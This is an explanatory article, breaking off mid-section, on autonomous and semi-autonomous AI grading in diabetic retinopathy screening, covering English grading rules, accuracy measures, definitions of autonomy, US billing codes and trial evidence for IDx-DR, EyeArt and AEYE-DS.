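# Autonomous and semi-autonomous AI grading in diabetic retinopathy screening: safety, liability and clinician oversight

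## Diabetic eye screening and how images are graded

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It often causes no symptoms until late, so health services in many countries regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for early signs. Trained graders, who are not always doctors, read the photographs. Software can now do some or all of this reading. In some clinics an automated grading system issues the result before any clinician has looked at the images, while in others it sorts the images for human graders or advises them. Judging either arrangement requires knowing the screening service's threshold for referral and how well human graders do the same job.

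### The disease and its treatment

Persistently high blood glucose weakens and blocks the vessels of the retina. This damage has three stages, according to *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers on screening. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges (microaneurysms) form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood, usually with no effect on eyesight. In the pre-proliferative stage, the bleeding and vessel changes become more severe and widespread. In the proliferative stage, so many vessels have closed that parts of the retina lack blood, and new vessels grow in response. These new vessels are fragile and they bleed and scar. The scar tissue can pull the retina off the back of the eye.

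Macular disease, or maculopathy, can accompany any of these stages. The macula is the central part of the retina, which people use for reading and recognising faces. When vessels near it leak, fluid collects and the macula swells (macular oedema), which blurs or distorts central vision.

Ophthalmologists treat proliferative disease mainly with laser burns scattered over the outer retina, which make the new vessels shrink. They treat macular oedema with laser or with drugs injected into the eye. Screening is useful because treatment does more to preserve sight than to restore it, and a camera can detect the disease long before the patient notices it. The committee's reviewers estimated that 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over in the UK had any retinopathy in 2017, and that 12.3% had a sight-threatening form.

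### Grades and the line for referral

Diabetic retinopathy worsens gradually, and grading schemes divide it into steps. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's international scale has five. England has its own scheme, with an R grade for retinopathy and a separate M grade for the macula. The table shows the approximate match between the international steps and the English R grades, using the R grade definitions in England's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (updated in December 2025).

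| International step | Signs in the retina | English grade | What follows in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | None | R0 | Routine recall |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | R1 | Routine recall |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than severe | R1 or R2, lower risk | Routine recall, or a surveillance clinic |
| Severe | Widespread haemorrhages, or marked changes in the veins or small vessels | R2, higher risk | Routine hospital referral |
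| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | R3A (active) | Urgent hospital referral |

Under the 4-2-1 rule, retinopathy is graded as severe if there are more than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in each of the four quarters of the retina, beaded veins in two quarters, or moderate abnormalities of the smallest vessels in one. A further English grade, R3S, covers proliferative disease that has stabilised after treatment.

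England grades the macula as either M0 or M1. A flat photograph cannot show swelling directly, so graders look for signs that go with it. An eye is graded M1 if it has exudate (fatty deposits from leaking vessels) within one optic-disc diameter of the centre of vision, or a large enough group of exudates elsewhere in the macula. A microaneurysm or haemorrhage close to the centre counts only if the patient's best visual acuity is 6/12 or worse (6/12 means the patient has to stand at six metres to read what a normal eye reads at twelve). The English definition of referable disease therefore depends partly on an acuity result that human graders have but software that receives only images lacks.

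Studies using the English scheme count M1, R2 and R3 as referable disease and R0 or R1 without maculopathy as non-referable. Lower-risk R2 and many M1 cases, though referable, go to digital surveillance rather than hospital. This is a clinic within the screening service that photographs people more often, at intervals of 3 to 12 months. Studies using the international scale usually count moderate or worse retinopathy, or any macular oedema, as referable. A patient with microaneurysms and a few small haemorrhages away from the macula has moderate disease on that scale, so would be referable. In England the same patient is graded R1 and returns for routine screening.

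The threshold for referral is based on the risk of progression. The official grading definitions, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, list the English grades beside the severity levels of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large American trial of laser treatment. Near the top of the R1 band, the risk of reaching proliferative disease within a year was 6.2%. It was 11.3% at the moderate level, where R2 begins, and 20.7% at the next level up. There is no sharp jump in risk that settles where to refer, and services with the same evidence have chosen different thresholds. In the same comparison, Scotland recalls patients at the moderate level in six months, while England refers them to an ophthalmologist. The labels are also misleading, because moderately severe disease is R3 in Scotland but R2 in England, where R3 means proliferative disease. Yet NHS Scotland's *The Scottish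 Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes the Scottish scheme as almost identical to the international one.

Differences of this kind can outweigh differences in how well the images are read. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight systems on images from the North East London screening programme in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025). They report the final human grades for about 200,000 screening visits in 2021 and 2022, including 131,669 with no disease, 39,668 with R1 and a healthy macula, and 24,479 with referable disease. A system that detected every case of retinopathy and never flagged a healthy eye would be perfect if judged on "any retinopathy". If it were judged on referable disease, all 39,668 R1 visits would count as false positives. Only 77% of visits without referable disease would then get a correct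 negative, which is below the 80% that England expects of its graders, even though the system had misread no images.

Accuracy figures also depend on the mix of cases. Of the 24,479 referable visits, 18,620 (76%) had only background retinopathy together with maculopathy. In such a population, an overall figure for detecting referable disease mostly measures how well a reader spots early macular changes, and it can change considerably even if detection of proliferative disease does not. Some studies also count ungradable images as positive results, while others exclude them. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only when the threshold, the population and the handling of ungradable images match.

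### How people grade images in England

The English programme offers screening to everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over. Staff put in drops to widen the pupils and take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, with extra photographs where needed. In the year to March 2018 the programme carried out more than 2.2 million appointments, and its graders have to read over 12 million images a year.

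Graders record on a form each feature they see, and rules in the screening software turn those features into a grade, so graders do not choose one by overall impression. This is not automated grading, because a person finds the features. *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015), the programme's guidance, describes a workforce of technicians, optometrists and ophthalmologists. A grader with no other clinical role must read at least 1,000 patients' image sets a year to stay in practice.

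A primary grader reads every image set. If the images are adequate and show no retinopathy or other disease, that reading can be the final result. As a check, the software sends a random 10% of these normal sets to a secondary grader. The secondary grader also reads every set that the primary grader marked R1, R2 or M1. When the two disagree, an arbitration grader decides. Sets that the primary grader marks as R3 or ungradable go straight to a referral outcome grader, who is an ophthalmologist or a senior grader working under the service's clinical lead. The referral outcome grader also reviews all agreed referable disease and decides whether the patient returns to routine recall or goes to digital surveillance, to hospital or, if the photographs are unreadable, to an examination with a slit-lamp microscope.

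Most patients' images are graded by only one person, although this is often described as a system of two or three readers. In the North East London figures, 65% of visits ended with a grade of no retinopathy and no maculopathy. If the primary grader alone decided nine in ten of those grades, then only one person checked the images in nearly 60% of all visits. Software that replaces the primary grader would become the only check in those cases.

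The programme's surveillance guidance, *Diabetic eye screening* (updated in 2024), sets minimum targets for how quickly services issue referrals after a positive result. Services should issue at least 95% of urgent referrals for active proliferative disease within two weeks of the visit, and at least 90% of routine referrals within three weeks.

After a negative result, the patient returns to routine recall, which gives the service another chance to find anything it missed. NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening* (2023) gives the recall interval as 24 months for people with two consecutive negative results and 12 months for people with background retinopathy. The National Screening Committee's reviewers say the 24-month interval is also open to people with background retinopathy, but York Hospitals, like NHS England, tell these patients to expect their next appointment in 12 months. The interval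 matters for safety because a patient whose disease is missed waits at least that long to be screened again, unless symptoms bring them in sooner.

### The measures of accuracy

Every accuracy figure compares a reader's answers with a reference standard, the grade that the study treats as correct. Sensitivity is the share of people with referable disease whom the reader flags. Specificity is the share of people without referable disease whom the reader does not flag. Patients want to know how likely their result is to be right, which predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have referable disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not.

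The table gives an invented example of 1,000 people. About 12% have referable disease, as in North East London, and the grader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 102 | 176 | 278 |
| Grader does not flag | 18 | 704 | 722 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 102 out of 120, or 85%, and specificity is 704 out of 880, or 80%. The positive predictive value is 102 out of 278, or 37%, so most of the people this grader flags do not have referable disease. The negative predictive value is 704 out of 722, or 97.5%, even though the grader misses 18 of the 120 people with referable disease.

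Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is in the population. If only 20 of the 1,000 had referable disease, the same grader would find 17 of them and raise 196 false alarms. The positive predictive value would fall to 8% and the negative predictive value would rise to 99.6%. A high negative predictive value in a low-risk population is therefore weak evidence that a grader can find disease, and sensitivity is the better measure of missed cases.

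### How accurate human graders are

England's screening programme expects graders to reach a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. It checks them with an online test, releasing a set of 20 cases each month. Under the participation rules, *Diabetic eye screening* (updated in 2024), a regular grader should complete at least ten sets, or 200 cases, a year. A grader whose sensitivity drops to 85% or below gets an amber flag, which prompts closer monitoring and perhaps more training. At 80% or below, the flag is red. Few graders get a red flag. *How we're getting it right for testing and training* (2017), a blog post from PHE Screening, the public body then responsible for the programme, showed four graders in the red zone on a plot of test results, at a time when nearly 1,600 were registered on the test system.

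Taylor and Widdowson report that the 85% threshold came from the results of 1,200 graders in 140,000 tests, which the programme used to identify outliers. It marks performance that is unusually weak for a working grader, and is not an estimate of how much missed disease is tolerable. England does not set a separate, stricter standard for proliferative disease, though missing it is far more dangerous than missing early maculopathy.

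Test scores probably overstate graders' everyday accuracy somewhat. An image set enters the test only if three high-scoring graders have read it and all agree on the grade, which tends to exclude the borderline cases that graders disagree about in ordinary work. The participation rules include a warning that results under test conditions do not measure live grading.

Rudnicka and colleagues provide better evidence on live grading. They reviewed every visit in two London programmes between March 2014 and December 2022 that ended with a final grade of active proliferative retinopathy. Primary graders had marked 5,567 of these 5,773 visits (96.4%) as referable, but not the other 206. The share marked referable fell with age, from 99.4% in the youngest group to 91.7% in people aged 75 and over, in whom cataract more often obscures the retina.

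Finding those 206 patients did not always depend on chance. If a primary grader marks proliferative disease as only background disease, the error is serious, but the case still goes to a second reader. Marking it as normal is more dangerous, because nine in ten normal sets go no further. In later North East London data from the same researchers, which cover both active and treated proliferative disease, primary graders called 95.8% of cases referable and recorded some degree of retinopathy in 98.4%.

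That gap in the pathway also biases these figures, because their reference standard is the final human grade. When a primary grader misses disease and the image set is not in the 10% sample, nobody else reads it, so the miss becomes the final grade and is counted as a correct negative. Since the sample is random, each miss found in it implies about nine more among the normal results that nobody reread. The true rate at which primary graders recognise active proliferative disease is therefore likely to be somewhat below 96.4%, but these data are not enough to determine how far below. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the same bias favours primary graders in comparisons with software, because when software correctly flags a case that the only human reader missed, the result is recorded as a false positive.

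## Which results are released without a clinician

Whether a screening result is autonomous depends on both what the software can do and how a service uses it. One clinic may have an ophthalmologist read every image before the patient gets a result, while another uses the same software and releases its results directly. Researchers have tested EyeArt, a grading system made by Eyenuk, in both roles. *Retinal Telescreening Systems* (2025), a coverage guideline from the American insurer Anthem, describes a study of 20,258 people that assessed whether EyeArt and two rival systems could take over steps of manual grading. It also describes a later trial of EyeArt as an autonomous system at sites that included primary care clinics.

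### Negative, positive and ungradable results

An automated grading system sorts patients into negative, positive and ungradable groups. Safety depends on whether a person looks at the images in each group before the patient hears the result. Nurses and family doctors who pass on the software's report have not checked it, because they are not normally trained to read retinal photographs.

After a false positive, an eye specialist examines the patient and finds no referable disease, so the patient has had an unnecessary appointment and some worry. After a false negative, nobody checks the patient's eyes again until the next screening, which in England can be two years away. After an ungradable result, someone has to retake the photographs, read them or examine the eye. The danger with poor images is that the software grades one as negative when it should have rejected it.

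The table shows what happens to each group in the four usual arrangements.

| Arrangement | Negative | Positive | Ungradable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | A grader decides | A grader decides | A grader decides | Radiology departments where a radiologist confirms or rejects each suggestion |
| Triage | Software releases the result | Human graders decide | Human graders decide | Scotland's national programme |
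| Autonomous grading with over-reading of positives | Software releases the result | A grader or clinician re-examines the images and may change the result | A person reads the images, or staff retake them | Singapore's national programme |
| Fully autonomous grading | Software releases the result | Software releases the result | Staff retake the images or refer the patient | LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) in American primary care |

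Triage and over-reading of positives are easy to confuse. Under triage, a flag from the software only queues the images for a human grader, whose grade is the first result. Under over-reading, the software's positive is a result that stands unless a human reader changes it. If the reader finishes before anyone contacts the patient, both arrangements release only negatives without a human reading the images. If the clinic tells the patient immediately and the reader looks some days later, over-reading releases positives autonomously too, and the reader can only correct a result the patient has already received.

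### Most patients get an unread result under triage

A triage programme releases negative results without a clinician, so it is autonomous for those results even if it is called semi-autonomous. Most screening results are negative. Software that sorted the North East London visits perfectly would release 65% of results without a clinician if set to flag any retinopathy, and about 85% if set to flag only referable disease.

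Most normal results in England also go without a second reading, but at least one person has seen the images. Under triage, nobody sees the images behind a normal result unless the programme has people check a sample.

The share of results that no human reads also depends on how cautiously the software is set. In the study of 20,258 people, EyeArt detected 93.8% of referable disease, but Anthem gives its specificity as 20%. As a triage tool, that version would have sent about four in five people without disease to a human grader, so it would have saved graders little work.

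Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, found a much larger reduction in reading workload. They used software from the Korean company VUNO to simulate triage on 6,904 photographs from Seoul National University Hospital. Three retina specialists had already read every image independently, so the researchers could calculate how each would have performed if the software had first removed the images it classified as negative. For diabetic retinopathy, each specialist would have read only 7.3% to 8.0% of the images. Average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%, and specificity barely changed.

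Triage cannot raise sensitivity in a simulation of this kind, because a specialist who reads only the images the software flags cannot find more disease than the same specialist reading all of them. The reported percentages correspond to 417 images that all three specialists marked as referable, 15 of which the software cleared. It therefore caught 96.4% of the unanimous cases, although its threshold was set to catch 99% on a separate set of images.

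Live screening would be harder in some ways, because Park and colleagues left out ungradable photographs and the 1.2% to 2.3% of images on which the two reference-standard specialists disagreed. They also counted images rather than patients. A patient avoids human reading only if the software clears all of their images, so the share of patients who avoid it would probably be lower than the 92% figure for images. At least one author works for VUNO.

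### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Triage sorts images by the software's answer, whereas a deferral rule sorts them by how likely that answer is to be wrong. Under a deferral rule, a person reviews an uncertain negative result but may not review a confident positive one.

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind for software that looks for 24 retinal conditions. A quality check first refers photographs with unusual sharpness, brightness or other features. The main model then classifies the remaining images, and a separate predictor estimates the probability that each classification is unsafe, meaning that it mistakes a normal eye for an abnormal one, or the reverse, or misses a condition. The predictor uses the main model's uncertainty and, where the extra computation seems worthwhile, its disagreement with a second, independently trained model.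 The system refers every image whose estimated risk is above a cut-off.

The researchers chose the cut-off using conformal risk control. They ran the system on *n* images with known diagnoses and counted *k*, the number of unsafe decisions it would have accepted. They then raised the cut-off as far as they could while keeping (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) at or below the target error rate. With 384 images and a target of 5%, *k* can be at most 18. The method guarantees that the error rate will meet the target on average if new patients come from the same population as the 384 images.

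The system decided 37.7% of the 640 test images itself. Its unsafe decisions made up 5.5% of all the images, close to the target, but about 15% of the images it decided. The target is based on all images, including those that a person reads. To keep errors to at most 5% of its automated results, a programme would need a much stricter cut-off. These rates do not carry over directly to diabetic screening, because 79% of the test images were abnormal and the software had to find many conditions.

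The guarantee failed on images from a different population. The system referred 87.4% of them, yet it still made unsafe decisions on 6.8% of all the images, which is more than half of those it did not refer. However, Sulman and colleagues caution that the diagnostic labels in that collection are unreliable.

Severe blur in the photographs lowered the average predicted risk from 0.357 to 0.125, so the rule relied on the software more when the image was worse. The separate quality check cut the highest rate of unsafe decisions on degraded images from 53.1% to 28.0%. *MultiRetNet* (She and Spivakovsky, 2025) proposed a simpler rule for diabetic retinopathy that sends an image to a clinician whenever its quality score is too low. The score separated good images from bad ones perfectly in a small test, but the researchers had made the bad images by blurring, rotating and recolouring 100 photographs.

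### Competing definitions of autonomy

*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, gives an influential definition of autonomous systems as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore. In *The Algorithms of Power*, published in The Ophthalmologist, he treats liability as a test of any claim to autonomy and calls software assistive if the clinician makes the final decision and is liable for it.

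This definition sets one condition about the workflow and another about legal liability, and a product can meet one without the other. If a maker declined liability for software that sends negative results straight to patients, the software would not count as autonomous, even though nobody would have checked those results.

The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves liability out of its definition. It publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that American clinicians use to bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, has three classes of software:

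- Assistive software provides relevant data without deriving a score or category and without drawing a conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the output.
- Augmentative software derives a score or category that contributes to the patient's care, but it does not reach an independent conclusion.
- Autonomous software derives such a result and interprets it, with no clinician taking part at the time.

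The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or action, and a clinician must decide whether to implement it. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a clinician intervenes.

The AMA summary table gives automated retinal imaging as its example of autonomous software and places it at Level I. LumineticsCore therefore counts as autonomous under both definitions. Abramoff holds that the software makes the final medical decision, but Richard Frank, a member of the AMA's panel, says in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

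That judgement is narrow. According to the same AMA table, autonomous output does not require a physician's interpretation, so a family doctor can act on the report without looking at the retina. The doctor can refer the patient after a positive result. After a negative result, the doctor has little to do except schedule the next screening, and has little basis for rejecting the result without having read the images.

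The definitions also differ on software that suggests a grade to a human grader. Abramoff would call it assistive because the clinician decides. Under the AMA's current wording, it is augmentative because a suggested grade is a category derived from the image. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) allowed an autonomous conclusion to take the form of a likelihood of disease, but the 2026 revision lists "likelihood of" among the phrases typical of assistive output.

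Authors disagree about whether triage counts as autonomous. Park and colleagues contrast it with autonomous referral, because an ophthalmologist still diagnoses every flagged image. Yet *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* cites software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist as an example of an autonomous system, and triage software handles negatives the same way. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* applies "partially autonomous" to tools whose every suggestion a radiologist confirms or rejects, so the software releases nothing on its own. The AMA classifies software by its output and that output's role in care, so one triage product could plausibly be autonomous for negatives and augmentative for positives.

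### The American billing codes

Three CPT codes cover retinal imaging to detect or monitor disease. They differ in who reads the images and where, according to AAPC's *Decode Ophthalmoscopy Reporting Confusion*. The table shows the wording that distinguishes each code, taken from Anthem's guideline, and the national Medicare rates from Corcoran Consulting Group's *2026 retinal imaging CPT codes and rates*.

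| Code | Reader | Distinguishing words | Medicare rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff at another site | "remote clinical staff review and report" | $18.70 |
| 92228 | Physician or other qualified professional at another site | "remote physician or other qualified health care professional interpretation and report" | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software, where the patient is | "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report" | $46.76 |

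Medicare pays about 50% more for the software's analysis than for a physician's remote reading. According to AAPC, a clinic can also bill separately for a physician to discuss the software's result with the patient and arrange follow-up.

Some payers, including Alabama's public insurance programme in Medicaid's *New Coverage for procedure code 92229*, use "automated" for 92229. In the AMA's scheme, "automated" is not interchangeable with "autonomous". It describes only how an algorithm gets from input to output, so software in any of the three classes can be automated.

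Payers also limit which patients can have an autonomous result. Alabama Medicaid covers one test a year for people with diabetes aged 22 or over who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Once a test detects retinopathy, the program expects an eye care professional to take over. Noridian, which processes Medicare claims, expects an ophthalmologist to take over at that point but allows occasional remote imaging afterwards.

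None of the three codes describes triage or over-reading. Corcoran Consulting Group says a clinic generally cannot bill 92228 and 92229 for the same patient on the same day. If a physician over-reads the software's result that day, the clinic can therefore usually expect Medicare to pay for only one reading.

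## How an autonomous system produces a result in the clinic

LumineticsCore, which most studies call IDx-DR, can give a patient a screening result during a visit to the family doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works and reports the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise it. The software is for people with diabetes aged 22 or over who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy.

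### From the camera to the report

The patient sits at a tabletop camera in the doctor's office. The operator needs no background in eye care. In the trial, operators who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye with a 45-degree field of view, one centred on the optic disc and one on the fovea, the centre of the macula.

An image-quality algorithm checks the four photographs within seconds, using separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If the photographs fail, the software indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the patient gets drops that widen the pupils. The operator waits until both pupils are at least 5 mm across or 30 minutes have passed, and then has up to three more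 attempts.

Once the photographs pass, a diagnostic algorithm checks them for the same lesions that human graders look for. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, a type of machine-learning model suited to images. The developers trained these on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design reduces the risk of racial bias, because the lesions look the same in everyone. They found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but their trial had only 25 missed cases, so it could have detected only a large difference.

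The result depends on a clinical threshold and the software's cut-off. The clinical threshold is "more than mild" retinopathy, which means level 35 or higher on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study scale, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. This threshold roughly matches moderate retinopathy on the international scale. The cut-off, which the developers fixed before the trial began, is the point at which the software's combined output counts as positive. A lower cut-off would catch more disease but also raise more false alarms.

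The clinic receives one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, more than mild retinopathy not detected, or insufficient image quality. A positive result comes with advice to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one with advice to repeat the test in 12 months. Some versions tested in Europe also grade the severity of the disease.

### The pivotal trial of IDx-DR

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites between January and July 2017. After clinic staff had used the software, a certified photographer dilated each participant's pupils and took a second, more detailed set of images. This set included stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice the area that the software analysed, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center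 graded the photographs without knowing the software's result, and the majority grade became the reference standard.

This comparison is demanding because the Wisconsin readers could see some disease that lay outside the software's photographs. If they had read the same photographs as the software, both would have missed that disease, and it would not have counted as a miss. IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the data were final.

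Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all the procedures and 852 had a reference grade. The table shows the software's output for those 852.

| Software output | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 |

The software produced a disease result for 819 people, or 96.1%. It correctly identified 173 of the 198 with referable disease (87.4%) and 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% come from a statistical model. The model adjusts specificity because the researchers needed more cases and, partway through the study, began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes.

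Both figures leave out the 33 people whose images the software could not read. A clinic would normally send these people to a specialist, so it is reasonable to count them as positive. Sensitivity would then be 88.0% and specificity 86.3%. Ten of the 33 had the disease, and counting them as missed cases would lower sensitivity to 83.2%. The choice matters little here because so few images were unreadable. Another 40 participants had no reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%.

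The trial's sensitivity estimate exceeded the 85% target, as the paper reports, but the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a few points below the target.

The missed cases were mostly less severe. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. Macular oedema was harder to detect. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and the software flagged 16 of them. The Wisconsin readers identified the swelling in only six of the 19, even with stereoscopic photographs. The software probably flagged some of the other 13 because of different lesions in the same eyes.

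Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that this kind of reference standard identifies. The software therefore compares well with an ordinary eye examination, but these studies do not show how it compares with trained graders reading photographs, as in the English programme.

Of the 238 people the software flagged, 73% had referable disease. This share would be lower in routine use, because the trial deliberately recruited high-risk people. At the published sensitivity and specificity, about 56% of positive results would be correct if 12% of patients had referable disease.

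### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

EyeArt also uses two photographs per eye and combines the outputs of several neural networks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, it returns a result within 60 seconds. It reports separately for each eye and adds a second result for vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema). Its makers tested it in a pivotal study at 15 sites, some of them eye clinics rather than primary care offices. The review *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for more than mild disease, and 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity for vision-threatening disease.

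Lim and colleagues compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists in 521 patients, using detailed stereoscopic photographs as the reference standard. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* reports that EyeArt detected 96% of cases of more than mild retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists detected 27%. The ophthalmologists made far fewer false referrals, with a specificity of 99% compared with 88% for EyeArt. EyeArt's false positives were mainly people with mild retinopathy or another eye disease, so some of those referrals may still have been useful.

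AEYE-DS, made by AEYE Health, needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of it. The rules for retakes and dilation were almost the same as for IDx-DR, and an independent reading centre again supplied the reference standard.

| Study | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Images readable |
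|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Tabletop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% | 99% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% | 99% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% | 99% |

The three studies screened about 900 different people, fewer than the 1,200 in the paper's title, because the 317 participants in AEYE-2 were also in AEYE-1. Few of them had referable disease. The AEYE-1 percentages are based on only 57 cases, of which the system detected 53, so the interval is wide.

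Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, present AEYE-DS as more accurate than IDx-DR. The evidence for this is weak, because these trials didn't test the two systems on the same patients and the systems' intervals for sensitivity overlap almost completely. There is better evidence for a practical advantage, since about 88% of AEYE-1 participants did not need dilating drops, compared with 76% in the IDx-DR trial. The result can also depend on who operates the camera. In a small repeat test, results from different operators agreed 98% of the time with the tabletop camera and 95% with the handheld one.

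### Why accuracy varies so much in ordinary clinics

Field studies of IDx-DR have produced very different figures. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues) lists several European results and adds new ones from seven clinics linked to Stanford University. *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients* (Sedova, Hajdu and colleagues, 2022) reports a small study from Vienna. The table compares these results with those of the pivotal trial.

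| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial, American primary care | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Netherlands, 1,616 hospital patients | 79.4% | 93.8% |
| Netherlands, 1,410 patients | 68% | 86% |
| Germany | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| Spain, hospital patients | 100% | 81.8% |
| Stanford clinics | 95.5% | 60.3% |
| Vienna, 54 patients | 100% | 47% |

Much of this variation comes from how researchers choose patients and decide what the right answer is, rather than from the software.

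The Stanford accuracy figures come from only 80 screening visits, those with both a software result and a later examination by a retina specialist. The clinics referred patients with positive or unreadable results, and most people with a negative result never had that examination, so positives were heavily over-represented among the 80. The published sensitivity and specificity correspond to 21 of 22 cases detected and 35 correct negatives among 58 people without referable disease. Reweighting the 80 visits to match the actual mix of positive and negative results lowers sensitivity to about 80% and raises specificity to about 89%. These figures are rough because the estimate of missed disease depends on a single patient, but they are much closer to the pivotal trial's results than the published figures are.

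The reference standard can change the figures just as much. A disagreement about one small haemorrhage can decide whether a patient counts as referable on the international scale. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, six ophthalmologists who supplied the reference grades had agreement scores (kappa) between 0.50 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. IDx-DR detected 141 of the 142 patients they judged referable. It also flagged 191 patients they had judged not referable, for a specificity of about 69%.

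Some of these apparent false alarms may be real disease that the human readers missed. In five Stanford cases, the specialists who read the photographs found no referable disease, but both the software and the in-person examination did. If the photograph readings had been the reference standard, all five would have counted as false positives. Dow and colleagues also found two patients whose photographs showed a haemorrhage that the examining specialist had not recorded.

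The mix of patients matters too, because populations with more disease often have a different range of severity. Advanced disease is easy to detect, but cases close to the threshold can easily be misclassified in either direction. The Vienna researchers recruited at a hospital eye department, where 20 of the 54 patients had at least moderate disease. They also excluded people with macular oedema, which the software has to detect in practice.

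Results also vary with the camera. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, the sensitivity of photographs for diabetic retinopathy was 77% with one handheld camera, 72% with another and 18% with a third. A system's accuracy with one camera is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy with another. The AEYE-DS studies tested tabletop and handheld cameras separately and found similar results.

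Accuracy varies similarly among other systems. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% on more than 100,000 consecutive visits. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 93.5% in 498 patients in the Canary Islands. Results were lower in a real-world comparison of seven systems cited in *Single retinal image for diabetic retinopathy screening*, where sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

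A recent meta-analysis by Chen, Chan and Chan (2026), *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, reports much more favourable results. It combined 28 studies, 22 of which evaluated automated grading systems. For referable disease, the software had an estimated sensitivity and specificity of 96.2% each, while human graders reading photographs remotely had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 87.2%. Chen and colleagues caution that this difference does not establish that software is better, because the software and the human graders were evaluated in separate sets of studies.

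The pooled estimate also does not reflect the low specificities published for the Stanford and Vienna studies, 60.3% and 47%. Chen and colleagues list both studies among those they included, yet the lowest specificity they report for any single study of software for referable disease is about 95%. The estimate combines many products, cameras and grading schemes as well, and is a poor guide to how one system will perform in a particular clinic.

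### When the software cannot read the images

Rejecting poor photographs guards against false negatives. IDx-DR rejects the whole set if even one of the four photographs fails the quality check.

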